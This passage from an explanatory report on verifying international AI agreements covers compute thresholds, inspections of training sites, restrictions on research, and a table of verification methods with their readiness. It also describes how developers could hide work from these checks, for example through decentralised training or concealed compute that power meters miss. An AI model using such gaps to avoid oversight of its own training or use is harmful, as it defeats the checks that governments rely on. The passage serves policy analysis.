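The coalition would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest tracing them through the supply chain, monitoring electricity use, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the banned level, but only 18 days to reach the level that needs approval.

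At monitored sites, inspectors would first check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would have continuing physical access until tamper-resistant monitoring was ready. For medium-sized training runs, they would also check that developers used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method could indicate forbidden research.

Restricting research is the most intrusive part of the plan. The coalition would ban work on better training methods and work that made violations harder to detect. It would rely partly on interviews with the researchers who have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, aimed at secret projects, declared organisations, known chips and the wider spread of the technology.

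Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist and advances in AI would make it less effective. Training spread over many small sites is a particular danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends cameras in data centres and checks for hidden rooms, but notes that extremely decentralised training on consumer electronics would undermine any monitoring focused on AI chips.

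### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can detect | What the inspector needs | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running answers | A different or compressed model; slight fine-tuning is much harder | The approved weights, honest logs and usually the random seeds | Usable now for open models |
| Fingerprints of internal values | Much the same, from fewer tokens | The approved weights and a server that saves fingerprints | In use in at least one training project |
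| Interface tests | Larger changes in answers, whatever the cause | Ordinary access and reference answers | Usable now |
| Cryptographic proofs | Answers that didn't come from the committed weights | The company's cooperation on every answer | Too slow for large models on published figures |
| Chip counters | Training on a monitored GPU | Counters the company can't falsify | Classifier tested; secure counters still missing |
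| Current sensor on a GPU | Training, or any undeclared work | Physical access to each GPU | Tested on single GPUs |
| Power meter for a whole site | Large synchronised training runs | A meter on the site's supply | Tested in simulation |
| Network taps | Traffic missing from the company's logs | A device on every outside cable | Design only |

Most of these methods would work better against careless companies than against determined ones. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing models in use and found that 15 already had a basis in commercial technology, but none was adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. The methods may still be good enough for a domestic law, since a company that cheats also risks exposure by its own staff. A treaty between rival governments would need much stronger evidence.

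Combining methods can make checks much more effective. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss if a company did everything possible to conceal it. On NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the upper limit was 1.16 times the chip's full declared capacity. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. The meter alone is a weak check because the energy used per operation varies with the number format and the data. When the inspector could also re-run the declared work and measure its power use, the limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions they considered. Even then, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could hide as much work as 590 GPUs can do, far more than training an adapter needs.
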